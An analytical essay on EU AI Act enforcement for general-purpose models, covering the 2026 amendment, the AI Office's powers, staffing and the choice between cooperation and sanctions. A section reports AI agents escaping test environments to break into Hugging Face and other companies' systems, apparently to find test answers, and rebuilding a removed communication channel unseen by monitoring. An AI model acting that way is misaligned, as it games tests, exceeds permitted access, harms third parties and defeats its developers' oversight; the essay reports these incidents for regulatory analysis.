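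Concern about safety is the explanation with the least evidence. Negotiators may have thought that catastrophic risk made the rules on models too important to delay, and some civil society groups opposed any delay. Michael McNamara, the Parliament's other lead negotiator, called a delay acceptable but warned about the dangers of a pause, according to IAPP's *Navigate 2025* (2025). But the recitals of the amending law don't mention catastrophic risk, even where they discuss dates. They discuss the harm from sexual deepfakes at length, so the legislators were willing to cite a danger that motivated them.

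The dates for models most likely stayed because the supporting documents existed and the enforcer was a single body that did not ask for more time. This is only moderately reassuring, because the same reasoning would have supported a delay for models if the Code had slipped to the end of 2025 or the AI Office had told the Commission that it could not cope. Administrative readiness protected the dates, and it can fail again at the next review.

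### What a year means for models

Delays matter more when the regulated product changes every few months. The year without fines began in August 2025, and in its first five months OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released at least seven leading models: Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The first two came out within a week of the duties taking effect. At that pace, the three companies would have released about 17 in the full year, not counting other developers' models.

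There are probably fewer models in the legal sense, because an update counts as part of the original model. Outsiders usually can't tell which versions share a pre-training run. Claude Opus 4.1 was an update of a model from May 2025, so its provider may have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

Capability gives a second measure. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated in March 2025 that the length of the tasks leading models can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It measured length by how long a task takes a skilled person, and counted a task length as within a model's reach if the model succeeded half the time. If that trend continues for a delay of *m* months, task length grows by a factor of 2^(m/7):

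- 12 months, the period without fines: 2^(12/7) ≈ 3.3
- 16 months, the delay for high-risk systems in listed areas: 2^(16/7) ≈ 4.9
- 24 months, the pause that companies requested for models: 2^(24/7) ≈ 10.8

At the rate METR measured, a two-year pause would have given providers time to go from models that can do a one-hour task to models that can do an eleven-hour task before the first duty applied. METR saw signs that progress had sped up in 2024, in which case the increase would have been larger. But most of the tasks involved software, and a model's danger does not rise in proportion to the length of the tasks it can do.

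If the EU had postponed the Commission's powers by 16 months, as it did the rules for hiring tools, the three companies would have released roughly 22 more models at the pace of late 2025 before the Commission could fine any of them. The Commission could have fined them afterwards for ongoing breaches, but it could not have recalled the weights of an open model that people had already downloaded.

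## What the 2026 amendment simplified, removed and strengthened

The Digital Omnibus left Articles 53 and 55 as they were but changed several related rules. A developer that sells a chatbot built on its own model now answers to the AI Office for both the model and the chatbot. From December 2027, it can also be fined for failing to give some business customers the information they need. Its duty to train its staff is now lighter.

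### From proposal to final text

The European Commission proposed only some of these changes in November 2025. The European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) and the Council's position each altered the proposal, and the negotiators changed it further in the final talks.

| Point | Commission proposal | Parliament and Council | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems built on the provider's own model | AI Office supervises alone, except AI in regulated products | Both wanted more exceptions | AI Office supervises alone, with a longer list of exceptions |
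| AI Office's powers over these systems | Commission to define them later | Both agreed | Written into the Act |
| AI Office's resources | Staffing estimate, no legal clause | Parliament asked for adequate resources | A general clause |
| AI literacy | Governments encourage companies | Parliament kept a duty on companies | Companies must take supportive measures |
| Use of sensitive personal data to correct bias, including in models | Where necessary and proportionate | Both wanted strict necessity | Only where strictly necessary |
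| AI-made sexual images without consent | Nothing | Parliament and several governments wanted a ban | Ban |
| Records of the AI Office's contacts with providers of models with systemic risk | Nothing | Parliament asked for them | Nothing |

The change in the second row is probably the most important. The Commission wanted to set out the AI Office's powers, including its power to fine, in an implementing act. The final law sets out these powers in full and leaves only procedural details for later, so the Commission cannot narrow them without a new law.

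The last row concerns models directly. Parliament's committees wanted the AI Office to keep organised records of its communications with providers of models with systemic risk. These records would have helped auditors or a later head of the office check what a company had promised in informal talks. The request was in a recital, so it would not have been binding, but the final law omits it.

The Omnibus also ended the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity.

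### Which systems the AI Office supervises

The 2024 text already gave the AI Office powers over systems whose provider had also made the underlying model, but it did not expressly exclude national authorities. Under the new Article 75, the office alone supervises two groups of systems:

- systems built on a general-purpose model, if the same company or another company in the same undertaking (roughly, a corporate group) developed both; and
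- systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, which EU law defines as one with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The first group has exceptions. National authorities remain responsible for AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. Parliament had asked for the exception for critical infrastructure. Most of the other exceptions resemble those in the Council's position, which SCL's *Council of the EU agrees position to streamline rules on AI* summarises.

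The AI Office therefore supervises ChatGPT, while a national authority supervises a start-up's tutoring app built on an OpenAI model. The AI Office also supervises a chatbot inside a very large social network, regardless of who made its model. National authorities still supervise employers that use ChatGPT at work, so OpenAI and an employer can answer to different regulators for what each does with the same chatbot.

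The Commission argued that a single regulator would spare companies conflicting decisions and that member states were struggling to hire specialists. An office that already evaluates a model should find it easier to judge a product built on it. But if the AI Office chooses not to act against the provider, no national authority can do so under the Act.

### How a case against a system would run

Suppose a large developer's chatbot makes realistic sexual images of real people without their consent, and the Irish authority receives complaints. A case could go as follows:

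1. The Irish authority sends the AI Office a reasoned request. The office has at most four months to state whether it will act and, if not, why. It can also act on its own initiative or on a complaint.
2. The office asks the developer for information. The developer may decline a simple request but risks a fine if it answers misleadingly. If the office makes the request by formal decision, the developer must answer.
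3. Officials may enter the developer's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but cannot review whether it is necessary.
4. With reasonable grounds for suspicion, the office opens a formal investigation. The developer can offer commitments, such as better filters, and the office can make them binding and close the case. It may reopen the case if the facts change, the developer breaks its commitments or its information was wrong.
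5. Otherwise the office sends preliminary findings and then adopts a decision, which can order changes and impose a fine. It can also have a system withdrawn or recalled.
6. If the developer still does not comply, the office can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of delay.

A company with an annual turnover of 10 billion euros has an average daily turnover of about 27.4 million, so the maximum penalty is about 1.4 million euros a day, or 41 million for a 30-day delay. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

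The office's power to inspect premises applies only in the EU, so it is weaker against American developers, whose main laboratories are elsewhere. For those laboratories, the office would have to rely on documents, remote inspections and orders requiring developers to give it access to a system.

Until the requirements for high-risk systems start in December 2027, the office also has few rules to enforce with these powers, mainly the bans, the transparency rules and the literacy duty.

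### The powers over models are different

Articles 75a to 75c apply to systems, but the AI Office's powers over models still come from Articles 88 to 94 and 101, which the amendment did not strengthen.

| Power | Over models | Over systems under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Demand information | Yes | Yes |
| Get access for testing | Yes, including to source code | Yes |
| Enter business premises | No express power | Yes, in the EU |
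| Make commitments binding | Yes, on reducing systemic risk | Yes, on any relevant rule |
| Impose daily penalties | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine | 3% of turnover or 15 million euros | The same for most breaches; 7% or 35 million for banned practices |

So the AI Office can send inspectors to find out why a chatbot produces sexual images, but it can't send them to a company it suspects of hiding test results on biological weapons. It can demand the results, evaluate the model and fine the company for misleading answers. But the Office can't easily ask for a document it doesn't know exists, and an inspection is one of the few ways to find one.

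The new powers may still help indirectly to enforce the duties on models. Article 75a(8) restricts the use of information from these investigations to "the purpose of this Regulation", which includes those duties. If inspectors looking into a chatbot came across a suppressed safety report on its model, the office could probably use it in a case under Article 55. The developer would no doubt object if the inspection looked like a pretext, and no court has ruled on whether such use is allowed.

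### The clause on resources

The amendment adds a good deal to the AI Office's work. The Office will receive reports of serious incidents from providers of the high-risk systems it supervises. It will also be responsible for outside assessments of some of these systems, though it must delegate the testing to certified bodies at the provider's expense. It may also run its own sandbox, which the Commission expected to open in 2028.

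Under Article 64(3), the office "shall be allocated adequate resources" to do its job. The clause makes obvious understaffing harder to defend, but it sets no staff number, minimum budget or deadline, and does not define what is adequate. It also applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the Parliament and the Council can still give the office less than it needs.

Recital 29 is more specific and calls for enough permanent staff with technical expertise for the office to work "within reasonable timeframes", but recitals are not binding. In its public summary of the law, the European Parliament writes that the Commission "will allocate" adequate resources, which is firmer than either passage.

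The Act is stricter with member states than with the AI Office. Under Article 70, member states must report to the Commission every two years on whether their authorities have adequate resources. For the AI Office, Article 112 requires only an evaluation by the Commission itself, due by August 2028. A yearly public report on the Office's staff and open cases would have been easy to add.

Enforcement will not do much to fund the office either. The office can recover the cost of investigating companies that broke the rules, but fines go to the EU's general budget.

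### The AI literacy duty

The change to Article 4 is the clearest example of the amendment weakening a rule. Companies previously had to take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now they only have to support the development of AI literacy.

Suppose a recruitment firm gives 200 employees a chatbot, and half of them don't know it can invent facts. Under the old text, this gap in their knowledge was evidence that the firm had done too little, although the firm could reply that it had tried its best. Under the new text, a short online course may be enough, even if nobody learns much from it.

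The European Commission had wanted to go further and replace companies' AI literacy duty with a duty on governments to encourage the companies. In early March 2026 the Council's presidency circulated a marked-up version of the proposal that kept this idea. In the Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026), Estonia objected that AI literacy is itself "necessary for competitiveness" and that governments should help companies meet the duty instead of taking it over. The final article is closer to the views of Estonia and Parliament, because companies still have a duty and governments must support them.

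The amendment weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4 but exposed some companies to possible EU fines for breaching it. The Act's main list of breaches that carry fines does not include Article 4, so penalties had depended on national law. Article 75c(4) now lets the AI Office fine the companies it supervises for breaking any provision that applies to them. These include companies that make both a model and a chatbot.

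The change matters little for catastrophic risk, because Article 4 mostly concerns ordinary use of AI at work and the duties to evaluate dangerous models do not depend on it.

### Whether the amendment reduced protection

The European Union presents the amendment in recital 2 as a way to ease compliance "without reducing the level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights". On a close reading, this phrase covers the measures that clarify the rules or make them easier to follow, but perhaps not the new dates. The table applies the four questions (what, which companies, when and what follows a breach) to the main changes.

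| Change | Which answer changes | Effect on protection |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on models, Articles 53 and 55 | None | None |
| AI literacy | What: less. After a breach: EU fines for some companies | Lower |
| Dates for high-risk systems | When: later | Lower for now, and for longer where older systems stay exempt |
| Public register of systems judged not high-risk | What: shorter entries | Slightly lower |
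| Fines on mid-sized companies for most breaches involving systems | After a breach: a lower maximum | Slightly lower |
| AI in machinery | What: the Commission will set the requirements under machinery law | Depends on the Commission |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images without consent | What: more | Higher |
| Duties of companies that supply high-risk systems | What: clearer. After a breach: new fines | Higher |
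| AI Office's powers over systems | After a breach: stronger powers, but a single enforcer | Higher if the office uses them |

Recital 2 is therefore accurate for the duties on models but wrong for the literacy duty. It also poorly describes the changes to the register. The Commission had proposed to stop registering systems that companies consider not to be high-risk, and both the Parliament and the Council restored registration in a simpler form. But the law deleted the company's summary of its reasons for that classification, the information an outsider would most want to check.

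In November 2025 the Commission expected its proposal not to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because it did not change the Act's scope or substantive requirements. The final law moved machinery to separate legislation and revised the definition of a safety component, so that reasoning no longer applies. The revised definition probably excludes few dangerous systems, because it still covers any component whose failure would endanger people.

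The ban on sexual images has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers apps made to produce such images, and also general-purpose image generators if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. Under recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely. Providers must also respond when users get around the safeguards. Article 55 contains no equally explicit condition for releasing a model that could help someone build a weapon.

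The change for suppliers also affects model developers. Under Article 25(4), a company whose product becomes part of another company's high-risk system must agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The amendment adds AI models by name to the list of products and makes breaches punishable by fines, which the Commission had not proposed. If a hospital software firm builds a high-risk system on a large developer's model, the developer can no longer refuse such an agreement without risking a fine. The duty also applies to developers who publish their models as open-source.

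### The competitiveness argument

The case for simplification is that compliance costs hold back European companies, that these provisions cause a significant share of those costs, and that legislators can cut the provisions without losing protection.

Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made the best-known version of the general case in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the Commission. It counted around 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It cited the AI Act's extra duties for models above the compute threshold as an example of a precautionary approach. But Draghi also blamed fragmented markets, a shortage of risk capital and expensive energy, none of which the Omnibus addresses. In September 2025 he called for a pause in the rules for high-risk systems but not in the rules for models, and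 said the Code had helped to clarify responsibilities.

The evidence that these provisions are expensive is weaker. The Commission's estimate of savings, at most 433 million euros, covers businesses, public authorities and citizens together. It also applies to the proposal, which would have freed companies from the literacy duty and from registering systems they judged not to be high-risk. The final law kept lighter versions of both requirements, so it presumably saves less from those changes.

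The Commission also relied on consultations, which drew 718 responses in the first round, 513 in the second and 106 from a panel of small and medium-sized firms. The responses can show where companies find the law confusing, but they are weaker evidence of its total cost because companies that want lighter rules have an obvious reason to answer.

Outside estimates of the Act's cost vary widely. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, estimated that the proposed Act would cost 31 billion euros over five years and reduce European investment in AI by almost 20%. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies replied that the Center for Data Innovation had used their cost figures but applied the costs of high-risk systems far too broadly. Neither group estimated the cost of the duties on models, which were not yet in the proposal.

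Legislators can cut costs without losing protection in some provisions but not in others. For example, companies no longer need to show separately that a product meets the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements if it meets those of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act. That removes duplicate work and should not reduce safety. The literacy change does reduce protection, because it saves money by requiring less of companies.

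### Whether the argument reaches the largest developers

The competitiveness argument for repeal applies only weakly to the duties in Article 55. Most of the companies that have these duties are American, so repeal would save Europe's competitors more than it would save European firms. Within the EU, the duties apply to every provider wherever it is based, so they do not favour foreign companies. The cost is also small relative to a large developer's turnover. In a hypothetical example, a developer that needs 40 specialists at 250,000 euros each to carry out the duties would spend 10 million euros a year, or 0.1% of a turnover of 10 billion.

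The best reply is that the burden is heavier for smaller European developers. The same 10 million would be 10% of a turnover of 100 million, and being small does not exempt a developer from most of the work if its model is above the compute threshold. A European developer also depends on its home market, while an American company can release a model elsewhere first. This is a real disadvantage, and fines make it worse. A European developer with a turnover of 100 million euros and fewer than 750 employees now risks at most 3 million for most breaches involving a system, because the amendment applies the lower of the two maximum figures to mid-sized companies. It still risks up to 15 million for a breach involving a model, because Article 101 uses the higher figure.

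That is an argument for helping small developers, for instance with free access to evaluators or a lower cap on their fines, but not for relieving the largest companies of their duties. Small developers should still have to test their models, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it.

A second reply is that the duties also hurt European companies downstream, through higher prices or later releases in the EU. Later releases could hurt more, since a firm that waits three months for a better model loses time to foreign rivals. But downstream companies also benefit when model developers have to test and document their models. Without those duties, a hospital software firm would have to do more of that work itself, with less access and less expertise. Cutting them could shift work onto the smaller European companies that simplification is supposed to help.

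### Further changes already planned

The amendment schedules more changes. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify which requirements for AI in regulated products it will limit because other EU laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission's new requirements for AI in machinery must apply by 2 August 2028. Neither power applies to the duties on general-purpose AI models.

In its proposal, the Commission linked the Omnibus to a "Digital Fitness Check" of the EU's digital laws as a whole. If that review leads to another amending law, the duties on general-purpose AI models would be open to negotiation again, even if the Commission did not propose to change them. The Parliament and the Council went beyond the Commission's proposal in 2026 when they added the ban on sexual images, and they could equally go beyond a future proposal to remove a protection.

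## How far the AI Office uses its powers

The 2026 amendment did not change the AI Office's powers over model providers, so their effect now depends on how the office uses them. In the first four months it used only the mildest one, requests for information. According to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026), the Commission was still assessing replies from OpenAI and Anthropic in early December 2026. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open that month or in January. As of 6 December there was no public sign of an evaluation, order or fine involving any model provider.

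### The powers in order

The AI Office's powers range from mild to severe. Before taking any of the steps in Articles 91 to 93, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

| Step | What the Commission or its AI Office can do | What has to come first | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request (Article 91) | Demand a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance | Nothing, not even a suspicion | Yes, since 24 August |
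| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access through an interface or to source code | Consulting the member states' Board, and either insufficient answers under Article 91 or a systemic risk to investigate | None |
| Risk measures (Article 93) | Require the provider to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern | None |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit the model's availability in the EU or take it off the market | A judgement that this is necessary and appropriate | None |
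| Fine (Article 101) | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher | A finding of intent or negligence, after the provider has had a chance to reply | None |

The office doesn't have to take these steps in order, and can fine a provider for a misleading answer to its first request. Article 101 sets a single maximum fine, so a misleading answer can cost as much as a missing risk assessment. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for withholding information or access, which is not in Article 101. A provider that ignores the first request, however, risks a fine for not answering only if the Commission sends a second one, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

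An evaluation to check compliance depends on the answers a company gives under Article 91. Documents that the company hands over voluntarily do not count as such answers, so every month of informal talks delays the evaluation. An evaluation of systemic risk does not depend on Article 91 answers. Under the Act, the office can start one "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, so an alert helps but is not required.

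Article 93 also lets the Commission settle with providers. If a provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it sees no further grounds for action. Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, compares this to competition law, where companies often end an investigation by promising to change their conduct, without a formal finding that they broke the law. Settlements could produce better safeguards years before a court case would, but they could also produce vague assurances. Much depends on whether the Commission publishes the commitments.

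The Commission has publicly mentioned its most severe power but has not used it. On 11 September 2026, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. But a recall may be less of a threat than it sounds. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, points out in Tech Policy Press' *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (2026) that a provider can say it has fixed the problem, or that it has shut the model down and now uses another. Pandit would prefer the AI Office to specify which mitigation measures it could require, such as cutting a model's internet access until the provider has solved its safety problems.

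### From talks to formal requests

The AI Office relied on technical compliance dialogues during the first year, when it could not yet impose sanctions. The European Commission calls these dialogues "a first tool of choice" and said they would continue and, if anything, intensify after August 2026. It reserves the formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, found the supervision during that first year "very cooperative".

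The limits of this approach showed in May 2026, when the EU did not have access to Mythos, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that Commission officials planned to visit San Francisco to learn more about the model and ask for access, which they could not require at that point.

The formal requests began on 24 August, three weeks after the powers did. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen told Euractiv that they covered three subjects:

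- how developers protect their models, so that neither people nor an AI can steal them;
- how much access outside evaluators get, and what developers do with outside recommendations on safety; and
- how developers monitor the use of a model after release.

The Commission also sent questions about copyright to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal enquiries. These were easy cases to start with, since anyone can check whether a company has published a summary. The Commission sent the safety questions to fewer providers because, Virkkunen said, it had already been in close dialogue with some developers and did not need to ask them formally.

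That explanation is reasonable, but it means the developers the office knows best may have given most of their answers informally. Article 101 penalises misleading answers to formal requests, so a developer risks much less by leaving something out of a conversation.

The next requests concerned specific incidents in which AI agents had broken out of tests and into other organisations' computers. dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office had judged those documents insufficient, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

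*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a report that in November the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. This was probably a second round of requests, not a late report of the first. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) says that the panel had contributed questions since its special meeting on 9 October, when the first requests were already in the news.

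### How many people do the work

Published figures for the AI Office's staff range from about 35 to 145, and most of them are probably right about something.

In June 2026 Virkkunen told a member of the Parliament that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). In late July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit that would use the new powers at 36 people. Two days later, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) quoted two different counts, one from a Commission official and one from Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigns for stronger enforcement.

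| Date | Who gave the figure | Number | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Virkkunen | More than 140 | The whole office |
| June 2026 | Virkkunen | Over 40 | AI safety unit |
| 28 July 2026 | Stan | 36 | The unit that evaluates models |
| 30 July 2026 | Commission official | 145 | The whole office, in six teams |
| 30 July 2026 | Commission official | 34 | Regulation and compliance team |
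| 30 July 2026 | Commission official | 38 | AI safety team |
| 30 July 2026 | Touzet | About 35 | People working on enforcement |

Most of the difference comes from what each person counted. The office also promotes the use of AI in Europe and supports companies, so the figure of 145 is a poor measure of its enforcement staff. The smaller figures each seem to describe a single team. Touzet's 35 is close to the size of either the compliance team or the safety team, but it could also be an estimate of the people in both who work on enforcement. The safety team's fall from over 40 to 38 within weeks could reflect departures or a different way of counting temporary staff.

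The two teams closest to the work had a combined 72 people in July, half of the office, which is not many for the task. The August copyright questions alone went to more than 30 companies, about one for each member of the compliance team. The 2026 amendment has since given the office a large number of AI systems to supervise too.

The Commission has asked for 38 more posts for the new enforcement tasks, but whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to these two teams, they would have 110 people. Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 people for the supervision of general-purpose models by 2030.

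The office can draw on outside expertise. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a lead scientific adviser (Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford), a secure tool for whistleblowers, and a channel for companies to report the provider of a model they build on. The 60 members of the scientific panel include Yoshua Bengio and several people who test models professionally. But they serve part-time and in a personal capacity, and an outside expert cannot draft a decision that will withstand a court challenge.

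### The intrusion into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The models had escaped from a closed test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face's production infrastructure. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend. The models were apparently trying to find the answers to the test they were taking.

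Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises further details that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference in August. Copies of the models had shared working methods with one another. When OpenAI removed their means of sharing, a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days. OpenAI's monitoring caught none of this, and an unrelated outage led the company to notice it about two months late.

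#### What the law required

The intrusion is clearly the kind of event that Article 55's duties on systemic risk and incident reporting address. OpenAI has signed the Code, whose mandatory list includes both loss of control and cyberattacks.

It is less certain that those duties applied, because Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Küsters, of the German think tank cep, describes the model as unreleased and concludes that OpenAI probably had no clear duty to report. The Digital SME Alliance argues that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released and available in Europe, so its provider had to secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI has said that two models were involved, so both descriptions may be partly right.

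The Commission reads the Act broadly. It told Tech Policy Press that the duties cover a model's whole life, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The Act gives this reading some support, because Article 55 mentions risks that come from a model's development, and a provider may have to notify the Commission during training. But Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment when something enters the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but an escape hardly fits the Act's definition of such testing, which is testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory.

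The Commission's argument is stronger for the released model than for a model that never left the laboratory. It could strengthen its argument for the unreleased model by showing that the model came from the same pre-training run as a released one, since its Guidelines would then treat the two as one model. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the question of escaped test models as open, and it will probably stay open until a court decides it.

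Timing is a second difficulty, because the intrusion took place in July 2026, before the Commission could impose fines. A case would be much safer if it concerned inadequate containment or risk assessment that continued after 2 August, or the answers the companies gave in the autumn.

#### How the EU learned of it, and what followed

Commission officials said on 31 July that OpenAI had told them about the intrusion before making it public, and that Anthropic had done the same with its own incidents (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). Anthropic had just disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three companies during cybersecurity tests. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up "more formally".

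The reporting channel worked in these cases, but it had failed once before. In May, OpenAI models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes code to programmers. According to Tech Policy Press, the Commission has admitted that OpenAI did not submit the report the Act requires. OpenAI was reporting again by September, when the Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report about the company's agents taking over a German website, according to AFP's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026). Later that month, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a test.

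The Commission sent its formal questions about these incidents on or shortly before 9 October, about 80 days after OpenAI's announcement and 68 days after the Commission's powers began. That is slow for a technology that changes every few months, and the Commission could have included the questions in its late August requests. But the delay is not especially long given that it first asked for documents informally, read them and found them inadequate.

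The system worked moderately well in this case. The regulator heard about the incident early, asked for more information, and used its legal powers when the answers were inadequate. But it depended on the company at every stage. Nobody in Brussels noticed the intrusion, and OpenAI did not notice it for some time either.

### Cooperation or early sanctions

The argument for cooperative supervision is that developers know far more about their models than the AI Office does. With about 70 people in the relevant teams, the Office cannot find hidden problems in the internal testing of a dozen laboratories, so it needs companies to report them. Companies tell a regulator more if they don't expect it to use every disclosure against them. Aviation works partly on this principle, and Küsters recommends its independent accident investigations as a model for AI.

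The AI Office also has a legal reason to wait. If it fined a developer now for something that happened in a test and then lost in court over the research exemption, the ruling would confirm a limit on its powers that is still in doubt.

The events of 2026 also support the main objection to relying on cooperation. After a year of that policy, OpenAI had left an incident unreported, more than 30 companies had to be asked formally about copyright or training data, and the first voluntary documents on the break-ins were inadequate. Companies under commercial pressure will give safety paperwork less attention if neglecting it has no consequences. The dialogues are also confidential, so outsiders can't check how well they work.

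Before the powers began, researchers and civil society groups, including SaferAI, made the case for acting early in a letter to Virkkunen and Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. They asked the Commission to use its new tools "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the credibility of the whole regime depends on penalties in appropriate circumstances. Touzet told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. She said that, with so few staff, the office should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models, and should not ignore biological risks or loss of control just because there has been no visible warning.

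Christoph cites the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, as a precedent. Its main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and the Commission opened formal proceedings against X that December. None of the early cases led to a fine within the first year. Christoph thinks platforms still took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission asking questions and publishing preliminary findings. This is plausible, but he doesn't measure the effect. The team enforcing that law was also larger and had years of experience with competition cases.

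Three objections to early sanctions deserve weight. A big case could occupy most of the office's lawyers for years. The clearest breaches, such as a missing training summary, are often the least dangerous, so an office seeking a quick success might pursue those instead of more serious ones. And fining a company for an incident it reported itself may discourage other companies from reporting theirs.

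The last objection depends on what the office punishes, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that news of an incident costs a developer 20 million euros in lost business, whoever reveals it, and that the fine for failing to report is 100 million. A developer that cares only about money will report if that is cheaper than taking its chances:

- If the office does not fine the incident itself, reporting costs 20 million, and an incident that the office discovers costs 120 million. Reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above 20/120, or 17%.
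- If the office also fines the incident, at 50 million, reporting costs 70 million and discovery 170 million. The chance of discovery now has to be above 70/170, or 41%.
- If the office halves the fine for incidents that companies report, reporting costs 45 million. The figure falls to 45/170, or 26%.

An office that rarely discovers anything on its own should punish companies severely for staying silent or giving false answers, and be more lenient about incidents they disclose. But if it were lenient about every disclosed incident, companies would have much less reason to prevent them, so careless developers must still face some penalty.

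This makes the unreported incident of May 2026 a better first case than the intrusion into Hugging Face, even though the intrusion was more serious. A penalty for not reporting would encourage disclosure. The Commission could also argue that the breach continued past 2 August because the report was still missing. The case would still not be easy, because OpenAI could answer that the test was exempt research or that the incident did not meet the Act's fairly narrow definition of a serious one.

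The disagreement over cooperation and sanctions is mainly about how long the office should wait between one step and the next. The letter did not ask for fines in every case, and the Commission has not ruled them out. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute calls information requests "a necessary first step" but says they cannot enforce the Act on their own. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but the office lacks political backing, resources and expertise. Four months is defensible for a new regulator, but a year without an evaluation would be much harder to defend.

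### American pressure

The developers that matter most to the AI Office are mainly American, and the American government is openly hostile to European digital rules. When the Commission announced in the summer of 2026 that it would fine Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

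That is good evidence that a threat was made, but not that it had any effect. The publicly visible decisions suggest, if anything, that it did not. The Commission announced the fine on Google despite earlier American criticism. It sent formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, before the American midterm elections weakened Trump, and by December it was reportedly preparing to investigate both companies.

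American pressure could still have had effects that nobody outside the Commission can observe. Officials might have delayed a request by a month, dropped a question, or decided not to open a case. The reported investigations would open after the elections, and pressure or the normal pace of the work could explain that timing equally well. Uuk's newsletter cites a Financial Times report that the EU hopes a weakened Trump will make a global agreement on AI more likely, which could be a reason to wait. But the Commission asked its questions in October and November and was reading the answers in December, so the investigations may open after the elections simply because the work takes that long.

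Better evidence that trade concerns hold back enforcement could come from a document showing that officials recommended a decision and their superiors blocked it on those grounds. Another sign would be unequal treatment, such as the Commission acting against a European or Chinese developer but not against an American one for the same conduct. Meta may provide a test because it has not signed the Code, and companies that have not signed should expect more requests for information. If Meta has faced no more scrutiny than the signatories, the Commission will need to explain why, although a shortage of staff could also be the reason.

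On present evidence, American threats have raised the political price of enforcing the Act without visibly changing a decision about a model provider.

### Forbearance or preparation

We can infer very little about the AI Office's leniency from the number of fines in the first months, because a regulator that is still gathering evidence issues none, just like one that has decided to be lenient. Forbearance requires a known violation and the ability to act on it. The AI Office's actions after it finishes reading the replies will be more informative.

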